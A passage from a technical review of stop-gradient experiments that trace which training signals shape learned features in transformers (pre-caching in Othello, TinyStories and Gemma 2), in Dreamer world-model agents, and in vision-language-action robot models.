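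The split also doesn't match the present and future terms of Wu and colleagues, who sort gradient terms by the position at which the weights act. The gradient of the loss at position i can flow back through hᵢ and then, through attention, to the weights as applied at an earlier position. Wu and colleagues would call this a future term, because it trains an earlier position for a later prediction, but in the new split it belongs to the direct part for hᵢ.

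### Retraining without one of the parts

Rofin and colleagues use the split to retrain models with some of the gradient removed, and to measure what each part of the gradient contributed to a feature in an ordinary training run.

Myopic training removes pre-caching. M-untied training limits circuit sharing by using one set of weights for positions up to m and another for later positions. Later positions still attend to the keys and values of earlier ones, and gradients from later losses still reach the earlier weights. When training is both untied and myopic, nothing after position m can influence the weights used up to m.

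Untying removes only the weight sharing across position m, because positions on the same side still share weights. It is most informative when a task has two phases and a feature is useless throughout the first. In that case, m can go at the boundary between the phases.

Rofin and colleagues expect myopic training to be more restrictive than untied training. If a feature doesn't help with the immediate prediction at any position, myopic training doesn't reward learning it, and later layers can't build on it. This rules out many algorithms that need two rounds of attention. Untied training still lets every loss send a gradient to every computation it depends on. It mainly prevents one phase from benefiting from what the other has learned.

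### Measuring the parts in an ordinary run

Retraining with a restriction changes the whole network, so it can be hard to say what happened to one feature. The attribution method leaves training as it was and works in four steps:

1. Train the model normally and save its final weights, θ*.
2. Fit a linear probe for the feature. The probe's coefficients give the direction w.
3. Train the model again from the same initial weights, with the same random seed and data order, so that it repeats the first run.
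4. At every step, measure how far the feature is from its final value and how much each part of the gradient reduces that distance.

The second run is necessary because w and θ* don't exist until the first has finished. The measure of distance, which Rofin and colleagues call the feature mismatch, is

R = ½(w·hᵢ(θ) − w·hᵢ(θ*))².

The influence of a gradient part G is the inner product of ∇R and G. It is positive if descending along G moves the feature closer to its final value, and negative if descending moves the feature further away. Summing a part's influence over the whole run gives its integrated influence.

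In the two-position example, the total loss is lowest at θ* = 2.4. If the feature is h₁ itself, its mismatch at θ = 1 is ½(1 − 2.4)² = 0.98, and the derivative of the mismatch is −1.4. Multiplying −1.4 by each part of the gradient gives an influence of 2.8 for the direct part, 5.6 for the pre-cached part and 11.2 for the shared part. These add up to 19.6, so with a step size of 0.01 the predicted reduction in the mismatch is 0.196. The actual reduction is 0.186, because influence is a first-order estimate that ignores how the derivative changes during the step. With small steps, the estimated reductions over a full run should add up to roughly the initial mismatch, since the final mismatch is zero.

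This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Rofin and colleagues trained with Adam, a common variant that moves each weight by

−η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of past gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The running averages of the gradient's three parts sum to the running average of the full gradient, but the same isn't true of their squares. The method therefore keeps a separate m̂ for each part and divides all three by the same denominator, computed from the full gradient, so that the three resulting steps add up exactly to the step Adam took.

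Even if we divide the step exactly among its parts, we can't tell from that division what would happen without one of them. On the first step, Adam moves a single weight by about η however large the gradient is. In the example, the direct part accounts for 2/14 (one-seventh) of that step. Removing the shared part would shrink the gradient from −14 to −6, but Adam would still move the weight by about η, so the direct part's share would rise to one-third.

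The results also depend on the chosen endpoint and probe. A network might represent a feature along one direction early in training and along another by the end. The method would then assign little or no credit to the early learning, and might even count it as negative. A poor probe would give a direction that has little to do with the feature. The method traces the history of one representation in one run, and another seed could produce a different representation with a different history.

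It also takes a lot of compute, because each hidden state studied needs its own set of detached gradients. Most of the results below therefore cover only some positions.

### Two counting tasks

Rofin and colleagues first tried both methods on tasks where they knew which features a solution would need. In Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens of three types. The next ten tokens are all of the type that was most common in the first ten or, if types tied, a random choice among them. In Conditioned Majority, the output is the type that most often came right after the token "A".

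The feature of interest in Majority is the most common token so far. In Conditioned Majority, it is whether the preceding token was "A". Neither helps predict the first ten tokens, which are random. Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with ten random seeds for each combination of restrictions and set the boundary for untying at position 10. The table gives average accuracy on the first output token.

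| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Untied | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic and untied | 96% | 76% |

Majority needs only one round of attention, in which the model counts the earlier tokens. The count doesn't depend on anything computed at earlier positions, so a myopic model can still solve the task. Conditioned Majority needs two rounds. In the first layer, each position checks whether the token before it was "A". In the second, the model counts the tokens that passed this check. The check doesn't help predict the next token during the random phase, so myopic training provides no signal for learning it.

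There are only three types of token and ties are frequent, so a model can do fairly well by guessing from overall frequencies. The myopic models' 76% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that they learned three-quarters of this procedure.

Linear probes after the first layer broadly fit the expected pattern. During the random phase, both features were hardest to decode in models that were myopic and untied, and allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing made decoding easier. In Majority, the shared part accounted for most of the attribution during the random phase. The direct part became the largest at the tenth token, where the feature first helps with the next prediction.

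For Conditioned Majority, pre-caching produced the feature in the untied model, as expected, but the attribution results for the ordinary model showed no clear pattern. The untied model also represented the feature better. Rofin and colleagues suspect that gradients from the output phase pushed the ordinary model toward a less robust shortcut. If so, circuit sharing can interfere with a useful feature as well as spread it to new positions.

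### Othello and the squares that don't matter

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's pieces in a line. A transformer trained on lists of moves is never shown the board, but it needs some information about the board to predict legal moves. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that they could decode the board from such a model, OthelloGPT. Vafa and colleagues later found this internal representation of the board fragile, especially when different boards allowed the same next moves.

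Rofin and colleagues suspected that the model tracks a square less well when its contents don't affect the next move. They trained a six-layer transformer on about 5 million random games. They classified an occupied square as useful if changing the color of its piece would change the set of legal moves, and as useless otherwise. A square's classification can change from one board to another.

Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. To find out why, Rofin and colleagues calculated integrated influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

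| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helped the model learn useful squares but had no clear effect on useless ones. The other two parts still gave useless squares a positive signal, which explains why probes can recover them better than chance. This accounts for both sets of earlier findings, since the model learns the whole board but learns the squares that affect the next move more reliably.

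Most of the signal for useless squares came from the shared part. The midpoint of its interval is 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching. The retraining experiment suggests that pre-caching still matters in Othello. Myopic training was unstable, the myopic model never reached the ordinary model's performance, and probes recovered the board from it much less well.

Part of the explanation is probably that the shared part includes some effects of pre-caching. When a later loss trains the model to track a square at move 20, the effect on the same feature at move 24 counts as shared, even though the signal came from pre-caching. Myopic training removes these signals at all positions at once. It can also remove other features the model needs to work out the board.

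The numbers come from one training run, so the intervals don't reflect variation between random seeds. The two direct intervals also nearly overlap: one ends at 2.74 and the other starts at 2.85. Results for individual squares and moves were noisy. The direct part seemed to become less important relative to pre-caching later in the game, but Rofin and colleagues consider this tentative.

### Grammar and story position

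For natural language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They used ten random seeds for the myopic and ordinary models. They looked at 21 features, which were the ten most common parts of speech, the ten most common grammatical relations, and how far into the original story a token appeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. The excerpts began at random points, so the models had to infer this last feature from the content.

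Myopic training barely affected how well probes could decode the grammatical features. In the attribution analysis, the direct part had more influence on grammar than the pre-cached part in all four layers. The two methods have different weaknesses but their results agree, so it is fairly safe to conclude that a small model can learn simple grammar without pre-caching.

For a token's place in the story, by contrast, pre-caching had more influence than the direct part in the two middle layers, and its influence appeared only partway through training. Rofin and colleagues think the model may have started at that point to build a circuit that uses the feature.

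They also conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but this goes further than their evidence, because they measured the models' loss on existing stories, not the coherence of stories the models wrote. The difference in loss was still large, at 0.76, which means the ordinary models gave the correct token about 2.1 times as much probability, on geometric average.

### Two places to cut the gradient

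The TinyStories gap is more than six times the gap of 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2. This is surprising, since the TinyStories models are far smaller and Wu and colleagues found that the gap tends to grow with size. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detached values | Past hidden states | Past keys and values |
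| Layers and width | 12 layers, 768 activations each | 4 layers, 128 activations each |
| Training data | 4.6 million web passages, used once | 256,000 story excerpts, used about four times |
| Training steps | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Part of the difference could come from where the gradient is cut. Wu and colleagues detach the past hidden states, so the current loss can still train the key and value matrices, W_K and W_V, to read them.

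Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient at the past keys and values instead. W_K and W_V then get no training signal from reading earlier positions. They learn only from each position's attention to itself, which trains them poorly for gathering information from other positions. In a myopic model trained this way, earlier positions wouldn't prepare anything for later ones, and later positions would also be worse at reading the information that was there.

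The second handicap can't be total, because the query weights still learn from attention to earlier positions, and so do the weights that process attention's output. The myopic models also solved Majority perfectly, which they could do only by reading earlier tokens. But predicting a story requires a model to retrieve many kinds of information, and poorly trained key and value weights might do more harm there.

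This explanation is an inference from how the two papers describe their methods, and the released code for the TinyStories models may place the cut elsewhere. The other differences could matter just as much. Preparation may help more on children's stories, which repeat names and events, than on short web passages. Also, 1,000 steps might be too few for myopic models to catch up. To find out, someone would need to train the same model on the same stories with each version of the cut. Until then, the figure of 0.76 isn't a good guide to how much small language models depend on pre-caching.

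### Features in Gemma 2

Retraining a large language model twice to trace a few features would cost far too much. For Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues estimate the balance between pre-caching and direct learning from the finished model alone. They remove a feature from the hidden state at one position and record how much the model's predictions change:

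Q(w) = total change in the predictions at later positions / change in the prediction at the current position.

Each change is measured as a KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. The feature mostly affects later predictions when Q is high and the current prediction when Q is low.

The argument for Q is that the direct and pre-cached parts of the gradient both pass through the same hidden state and follow the same paths from there back to the weights. Their influence differs because the feature may affect the current loss and later losses by different amounts. Removing the feature gives an estimate of both effects.

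The argument generously assumes that a first-order approximation holds and that the model fits its training data perfectly. The proof also moves a matrix out of an inner product as if it were a single number. This step is valid only if w is an eigenvector of the matrix, which describes how a change to the weights moves different directions of the hidden state together. Even if Q were exact, it would describe only the neighborhood of the finished model, so it wouldn't show whether a feature started out as pre-cached and became useful for immediate predictions later. Q also leaves out circuit sharing.

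Rofin and colleagues took their features from a layer 15 sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. For each feature, they found texts that activated it strongly, removed it where it was most active, and followed the predictions over ten more tokens. They kept the 14,565 features whose removal had a noticeable effect.

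Features related to code and formal structure were common at both extremes. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest Q, about 13,711, and one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages had the lowest, 0.002. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, which makes sense because it mainly affects the next word. A feature for poverty and marginalized communities had a less extreme Q of 0.66.

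To test the pattern, Rofin and colleagues had a language model label each feature as formal or not, based on an automatically written description. Q varied more among formal features, where one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing Q by about 5.1, compared with 3.4 for the others. The researchers suggest that code often requires a model to prepare information for later, such as a program's structure.

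This would explain the high values of Q but not the low ones. Another possible reason is that the context almost fully determines many tokens in code. If the next token is one of these, removing a feature barely changes the current prediction, so the denominator of Q is close to zero and Q becomes enormous. If the later tokens are the predictable ones, Q becomes tiny. Rofin and colleagues also average Q over several texts, so one near-zero denominator can dominate a feature's score.

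A steering experiment gives some independent support for the link with high Q. Adding a high-Q feature's direction to the model's hidden states during text generation led to more code and punctuation, while low-Q features had no similar effect.

### Pre-caching and look-ahead

If information about later tokens gets into a hidden state through pre-caching, features with a high Q should be the most useful for predicting those tokens. Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps on Gemma's hidden states to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. They then checked which features the maps relied on by measuring how closely each feature's direction aligned with the map's most important directions.

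The correlation with Q was negative at every distance. The maps relied more on features that mainly affect the current prediction. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

The result favors breadcrumbs as an explanation for what linear probes find, including the future-token information that Ma and Rui decoded, but it is weaker evidence about how much pre-caching occurs. A linear map can use a feature only if the feature points fairly directly to particular tokens. Some pre-cached features may be intermediate results that mean little until later layers combine them with something else. For example, the check for a preceding "A" in Conditioned Majority is essential to the answer but doesn't favor any output token on its own.

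## Reward or reconstruction: what shapes a world-model agent

Unlike the language models above, which learned only from errors in predicting tokens, agents with a world model learn from several kinds of error at once. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that an agent can practice inside it. Its losses often cover both what the agent sees and how much reward it gets. Researchers have used stop-gradients to find out which of these losses shapes the agent's internal representation of its surroundings.

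The clearest tests involve Dreamer, a series of reinforcement learning agents. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second version, DreamerV2. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the third, DreamerV3.

### How a Dreamer agent learns

At each time step t, the world model does four things:

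1. A recurrent network updates a memory, hₜ, from the previous memory, the previous code and the previous action.
2. An encoder combines hₜ with the current image, xₜ, to produce a code, zₜ. The memory and the code together make up the model state.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses zₜ from hₜ alone, without seeing the image.
4. Separate heads read the model state to reconstruct the image, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode will continue.

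The encoder and the recurrent network are the shared trunk. In DreamerV2, the loss for one time step is

L = L_image + L_reward + L_continue + β · KL,

where the KL term measures how far the dynamics predictor's guess is from the encoder's code.

Two more networks learn the behavior. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward. Both train on imagined sequences that start from a model state in the agent's recorded experience. At each step, the actor picks an action, the recurrent network and dynamics predictor produce the next state, and the reward head predicts the reward. This repeats for 15 steps without generating any images.

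The actor therefore needs the reward head but not the image decoder. Detaching the decoder from the model state has essentially the same effect on the agent as deleting the image loss. Detaching the reward head is very different from deleting the reward loss, because a detached head would still provide a sensible reward for the agent to maximize in its imagined sequences, which it would lack without the loss.

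### Where the gradients stop

Ordinary Dreamer training already contains several stop-gradients. DreamerV3 splits the KL term in two. If q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p is the dynamics predictor's, the two losses are

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) and L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]).

L_dyn moves the guess toward the code, and L_rep moves the code toward the guess. L_rep has a tenth of the weight because an encoder can make its codes easy to predict by throwing information away. In the extreme case, called collapse, the code is the same for every image and the dynamics predictor is always right. The max turns each loss off once it falls below 1, which also discourages collapse.

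DreamerV2 also holds the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their losses don't change its representations. The ablation adds one more stop-gradient, in one of two places:

- **No image gradients:** the decoder reads sg(hₜ, zₜ), so the image loss trains only the decoder.
- **No reward gradients:** the reward head reads sg(hₜ, zₜ), so the reward loss trains only the reward head.

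As in the one-weight network earlier, a blocked head still learns, because the stop-gradient doesn't block updates to the head's own weights. But it can use only the information already in the model state. Suppose that one number in the model state, s, is 1 when a shot is about to hit and 0 otherwise, and that the reward head outputs v·s. The head can learn the value of a hit by adjusting v. If s were the same before hits and misses, no value of v would work, and since the blocked reward loss can't change s, some other loss would have to make s differ between them.

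### Fifty-five Atari games

In the DreamerV2 ablation, Hafner and colleagues trained a slightly earlier version of the agent separately on each of 55 Atari games for 200 million frames. They counted scores within 5% of each other as a tie.

| Version | Games improved | Games worsened | Ties | Gamer median | Clipped record mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| No reward gradients | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
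| No image gradients | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The gamer median is the median score across all the games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional gamer's score. The clipped record mean is the average score across all the games, on a scale where 1 is the human world record and higher scores count as 1.

The image gradient was essential to this agent. Without it, only rewards, episode endings and the KL term shaped the model state, and the agent barely improved on random play in most games. The reward gradient made little difference on average, so features learned for reconstruction were usually good enough to predict rewards too.

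The clipped record mean moved by only 0.01, but 37 of the 55 games changed by more than 5%. Gains in some games offset losses in others, so a near-zero average effect doesn't mean that the reward gradient had no effect on individual games. Hafner and colleagues suggest that some games improved because representations that aren't tuned to past rewards generalize better to new situations.

Some of these changes are surely noise. If the cut were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 22 would occur about a third of the time. The 3-to-51 split for images is far too uneven to be due to chance. The plots for the paper's companion ablations show only two random seeds, too few to establish opposite effects in individual games.

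The choice of average also matters. A median ignores how badly an agent does on the games below the middle one, while a few games can dominate an unclipped mean. The final DreamerV2 agent scored 40,445 on James Bond, where the gamer scored 303 and random play 7, so its normalized score was about 137. James Bond alone contributes 2.5 of the agent's mean of 11.33 over 55 games.

The ablation table also lists a large fall in this unclipped mean without reward gradients, from 11.33 to 6.18, but the 11.33 is probably a copying error. It is identical to the final agent's score, even though the ablation used an earlier version that scored lower on all three other averages. The axis for this mean in the accompanying plot is also marked only up to 6.

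### The same test in DreamerV3

DreamerV3's critic learns from recorded experience as well as imagined sequences, so value predictions can also help shape the model state. Hafner and colleagues therefore stopped the reward and value gradients together in one version of the agent and the reconstruction gradients in another. They ran both versions on 14 varied tasks and compared the learning curves with those of the ordinary agent.

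As with DreamerV2, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Dreamer differs in this from many earlier agents, whose representations learn only from rewards and values. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports that the reward and value gradients further improved performance on some tasks. Because the experiment cut both gradients at once, it can't show which of them helped.

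Together, the two ablations are good evidence that reconstruction, alongside the KL losses, was enough to shape a useful representation on most of these tasks. They also show that the rest of the Dreamer recipe needed reconstruction. But not every agent has to reconstruct images. MuZero, an earlier agent, had already learned to play Atari games by predicting rewards, values and moves, with no image loss.

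### Agents that don't reconstruct

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) removed the reconstruction gradient from DreamerV3 and added training signals from two heads, one that predicts the value of the current state and one that predicts the action the agent has just taken. A decoder kept behind a stop-gradient still reconstructed the images well, so the model state contained most of the visual information even though no image loss had shaped it.

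On 20 simulated control tasks, MuDreamer averaged 784.7, compared with a published 739.6 for DreamerV3. Its average fell to 628.8 without the value head, 648.0 without the action head, and 505.4 without either. Neither head helps choose actions, so these drops reflect the loss of their training signals.

Here too, agents with similar average scores differ greatly on individual tasks. MuDreamer scored 860.0 on Quadruped Walk, compared with 352.6 for DreamerV3, but only 603.6 on Finger Spin, compared with 818.5. Details other than reconstruction can evidently cause differences this large, because a later version of DreamerV3, which still reconstructs images, scored 811 on Quadruped Walk and 589 on Finger Spin. The scores therefore don't establish that reconstruction hurts walking and helps spinning. The later version averages 786 across the 20 tasks, so MuDreamer's small lead also disappears.

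The difference was much larger when Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with driving videos. MuDreamer averaged 517.0, while their reimplementation of DreamerV3 averaged only 83.6, not far above the 47.9 from random actions. DreamerV3's reconstructions showed the scenery but often left out the robot's body. A pixel loss weights every pixel equally, so a large moving background can take up most of the representation. Hafner and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Video Pinball, one of DreamerV2's weakest games, where the ball is a single pixel.

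MuDreamer also needed batch normalization, which rescales activations using their average and spread across a batch of examples. Without it, the features collapsed on some tasks. This suggests another reading of the Atari result, in which the image loss both supplies information about the game and prevents collapse, so stopping its gradient removes both benefits. A different safeguard against collapse might have prevented some of the damage.

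### Predicting the next representation

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, replaced reconstruction with a prediction inside the network. Their encoder first turns each image into a list of continuous numbers, uₜ. A predictor then uses the memory hₜ₊₁, which doesn't yet include the next image, to guess uₜ₊₁. The loss is

L_CDP = −cos(sg(uₜ₊₁), ûₜ₊₁),

where û is the guess and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The stop-gradient keeps this loss from making the target itself easier to predict. The encoder still learns from the loss, because earlier images affect the memory that the predictor reads.

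They tested the agent on Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft. The Crafter score gives extra weight to discovering new achievements.

| Agent | Crafter score (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradients stopped | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP without L_dyn and L_rep | 6.3 ± 1.9% |
| Dreamer-CDP without L_CDP | 3.2 ± 1.2% |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
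| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6% |

Dreamer-CDP roughly matched DreamerV3, although it collected less total reward (9.8 compared with 11.7). Hauri and Zenke conclude that most of the learning signal comes from latent prediction, in which the network predicts its own representations. Stopping the reward gradients lowered the score by 3.5 points and removing L_CDP lowered it by 13.0, so the ranking of latent prediction above reward looks secure. According to the paper's text, the first ablation affected only the reward head, but according to a figure caption, it also stopped value gradients.

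With the 9.9 points lost by removing L_dyn and L_rep, these drops add up to 26.4, more than the agent's whole score, so they can't be read as shares of it. Each loss depends on the others to be useful. Removing L_dyn and L_rep also changes more than the representation, because L_dyn trains the dynamics predictor that generates the imagined sequences. The low score may come partly from training on inaccurate imagined sequences.

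Other replacements work too. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, made a cleaner swap by keeping the rest of DreamerV3's objective. Their loss makes a projection of the model state match the encoder's features for the current image, while keeping different features uncorrelated to prevent collapse. The agent was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and substantially outperformed it when they shrank the task-relevant objects. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports that predicting the next image's features beat both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on four tasks with the same computing budget.

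So reconstruction was one way to supply a rich training signal, and another predictive loss can take its place, though performance sometimes suffers. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot's policy improved less when its world model was trained without the reconstruction loss. The paper notes that a different world model had planned better without a decoder, and suggests that learning a policy may require more visual detail than planning does.

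### Loss weights and collected data

The Dreamer ablations support a claim about which signal shaped the representation, but only for the tasks and loss weights tested. The weights matter because the losses differ greatly in size. DreamerV2's image loss adds up squared errors over 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, while its reward loss has one squared error. If every pixel is off by 0.1, the image loss is 4,096 × ½ × 0.1² ≈ 20.5. A reward prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.125. Stopping the reward gradient may have had little effect partly because the gradient was already small, and a higher weight on the reward loss could have made it more helpful or more harmful.

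Reinforcement learning also differs from the language-model experiments in that the two runs don't train on the same data. A Dreamer agent collects its own experience. If a cut makes it play badly, it may never reach the later parts of a game, and then its world model can't learn about them. The collapse in Atari scores therefore reflects both the direct effect of losing the image gradient and the effect of worse data.

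Stopping the reward gradient doesn't remove all of the reward's influence on the representation. The actor is still trained to maximize reward, and its actions determine what the agent sees and what the decoder learns to reconstruct. Many rewarding events are also visible on the screen, such as an enemy disappearing, so the model can learn the features that predict them from the image loss.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes a training setup that avoids the data problem. One policy explores using rewards the agent generates itself, such as for finding something new, and a separate policy learns the task. The task reward trains a detached reward predictor, whose gradients reach neither the world model nor the exploring policy. The paper compares whole representation strategies in this setup, and warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single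 loss. Training a second world model on the same exploration data, with the reward predictor attached, would isolate the effect of the reward gradient.

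## Why robot models stop following instructions

A Dreamer agent's trunk starts with random weights, so its losses can only add to what it has learned. Many robot models instead start with a trunk that has already learned from text and images on the web. Training on robot data can damage that knowledge as well as extend it, and researchers have used stop-gradients to find which training signal causes the damage.

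The damage can make a robot ignore its instructions. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is told to clear away a spoon but picks up a piece of trash instead. The robot can still grasp things, but its choice of object doesn't depend on the command.

### A language model with an action module

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, a written instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints, and outputs movements. Its backbone is a pretrained vision-language model, a network that can already describe images and answer questions about them. Developers train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks, hoping the robot will understand words that never appeared in those recordings.

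The first such model, RT-2, expressed movements as tokens, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). Tokens suit the backbone, but producing them one by one is slow. The token-based model π0-FAST needs about 750 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card to produce one second of movement.

Many newer models therefore add an action module, a smaller network that reads the backbone's keys and values through attention at every layer. Flow matching trains this module by mixing a recorded movement with random noise and having the module predict the direction from the noise to the movement. To generate a movement, the module starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps, each in the direction it predicts.

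The model π0 works this way and can update its movements 10 times a second, while π0-FAST can do so only 1.3 times. But π0's action module starts with random weights, and in ordinary training the gradients from its errors flow into the backbone. Driess and colleagues suspected that these gradients made π0 worse at following instructions.

### Cutting the path through attention

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks gradients from the action module into the backbone. Let b stand for backbone positions, which hold the images and the instruction, and a for action positions. With Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values, the attention weights are

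P_bb = softmax(Q_b K_bᵀ)

[P_ab, P_aa] = softmax([Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ])

and the outputs are

E_b = P_bb V_b

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a.

(The full formula also has a mask that hides some positions from others.)

Each action position attends to the backbone and to the other action positions in the usual way, but treats the backbone's keys and values as constants. Backbone positions never read action positions, so these keys and values are the only connection between the two parts, and the two stop-gradients block all gradients from the action positions to the backbone.

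Rofin and colleagues stop the gradient at the same point in their language models, but in the robot models the backbone's own losses still train the key and value weights to pass information between positions.

Cutting the gradient also removes the backbone's only training signal for robot control, unless another loss provides one. Driess and colleagues therefore train the backbone to predict the same recorded movements as discrete tokens, using the FAST tokenizer to compress each movement into a short sequence. The robot doesn't use these tokens when it runs, and a mask keeps the action module from reading them during training because they encode the movement it is learning to predict.

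The tokens are a substitute route, another path that carries an equivalent signal to the weights after one path is cut. The experiment therefore tests whether the backbone has to learn from the action module's errors in particular, not whether it has to learn about movement.

The full recipe has a third part, which is to mix in ordinary vision-language data such as image captions, questions about images and the locations of objects. The main versions differ as follows:

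| Version | Action tokens | Vision-language data | Stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | No | No |
| Joint training without vision-language data | Yes | No | No |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insulation without vision-language data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the robots did

In one task, a robot arm in a place absent from its training data had to open a drawer, put three objects in it and close it. The insulated model scored highest and followed instructions better than π0 or the model trained jointly without vision-language data. The weaker models also often failed to open the drawer, so following instructions wasn't their only problem.

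In another task, an arm had to clear 12 objects from a table, putting dishes in one container and trash in another as instructed. Joint training also did well when the models were trained only on data from that type of robot, but it completed less of the task than the full recipe when they were trained on data from many robots.

Removing the vision-language data hurt instruction-following much more in the jointly trained model than in the insulated one. With the data, the jointly trained model followed instructions well without a stop-gradient. Driess and colleagues conclude that either vision-language data or a stop-gradient can improve instruction-following. The data was especially important for objects the robot had never seen in training.

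Freezing the backbone protects its knowledge completely, but Driess and colleagues report that frozen backbones scored 0% on the drawer task and on folding shirts. Pretraining on web data evidently didn't give the backbone all the features these tasks need. The insulated backbone succeeded because the token and language losses could still update it.

The action tokens are a likelier cause of two other results than the stop-gradient. On the table task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the full recipe to reach similar performance. Choghari and colleagues later credited insulation with the full recipe's faster learning. But π0 also lacked the action tokens, and π0-FAST, which has the tokens but no action module to insulate, learned about as fast as the full recipe. Cruder tokens, which encode each number in a movement separately, also beat training on continuous movements alone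 but did worse than FAST, so the quality of the tokens matters.

The other result comes from DROID, a set of tabletop tasks on real robots. The full recipe scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each ±0.09. The 0.06 difference between the full recipe and π0 is well within the uncertainty, and here too the models differ in more than the stop-gradient.

The tests on the paper's own tasks were small, with ten episodes per task for each model. If a model succeeds half the time, ten independent episodes give a standard error of 16 percentage points. Partial credit for each object makes the scores somewhat more precise, but small differences between versions are still weak evidence that one is better.

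### Random weights, the flow loss or the data?

Driess and colleagues attribute the loss of instruction following to the new module's random initial weights, which make its early predictions and the gradients it sends back meaningless. This is plausible, but cutting the gradient path keeps the flow loss from affecting the backbone throughout training, including long after the module's weights stop being random. If cutting the path helps, the reason could just as well be that the flow loss itself pulls the backbone away from language, however good the module is.

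One of their baselines, Transfusion, helps separate the effect of random initial weights from the effect of the loss on continuous movements. It sends the noisy movements through the backbone's own weights, so almost nothing in it starts out random, yet the loss still trains the backbone directly. Transfusion followed instructions better than π0. Driess and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, and it does suggest that a model trained with such a loss can still follow instructions. But removing the separate module changes the whole architecture, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the initial weights.

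The contact-prediction experiment by An and colleagues suggests something similar. The contact head's gradient left success at 100% on tasks that required finding a distinctive object, but lowered it on tasks where the robot needed language to tell the options apart. So a gradient that doesn't come from a flow-matching action module can also weaken the link between words and actions, at least in one training run.

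Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, attribute part of the problem to the training data. A robot recording has many images and movements but usually only one instruction. If recordings of a cluttered table nearly always begin with the robot picking up the trash, for example, the image alone predicts the first movement, and the model can reduce its loss without using the instruction. Xu and colleagues argue that a randomly initialized action module quickly learns such visual shortcuts and then passes harmful gradients to the backbone.

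They therefore trained the action module first, on images and movements without instructions, while the backbone stayed frozen, then added language and trained further. They tested the models on picking up objects and placing them in containers, with random layouts that forced the robot to use the instruction. The table gives success rates averaged over four test sets, three of which had objects, containers or surroundings new to the robot.

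| Action module at the start of joint training | Gradient reaches the backbone | Gradient blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Pretrained | 83.0% | 80.5% |

Gradients from the random module were probably not the main problem, because blocking them did not rescue the model in the first row. Blocking raised success by 2 to 6 points on three of the test sets but lowered it from 66% to 40% on the one with unfamiliar containers. Pretraining the module helped in both columns, by 22 and 23.5 points. In the second column, the module couldn't affect the backbone, so pretraining must have helped by making the module itself better. The gain in the first column was similar, so protecting the backbone probably accounts for little of it.

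The blocked versions don't exactly match Driess and colleagues' recipe. Xu and colleagues list the vision-language model in these versions as not fine-tuned, so it was in effect frozen and had no action tokens to learn from. That may explain the poor result with unfamiliar containers. Xu and colleagues' results support their conclusion that a stop-gradient isn't necessary for following new instructions.

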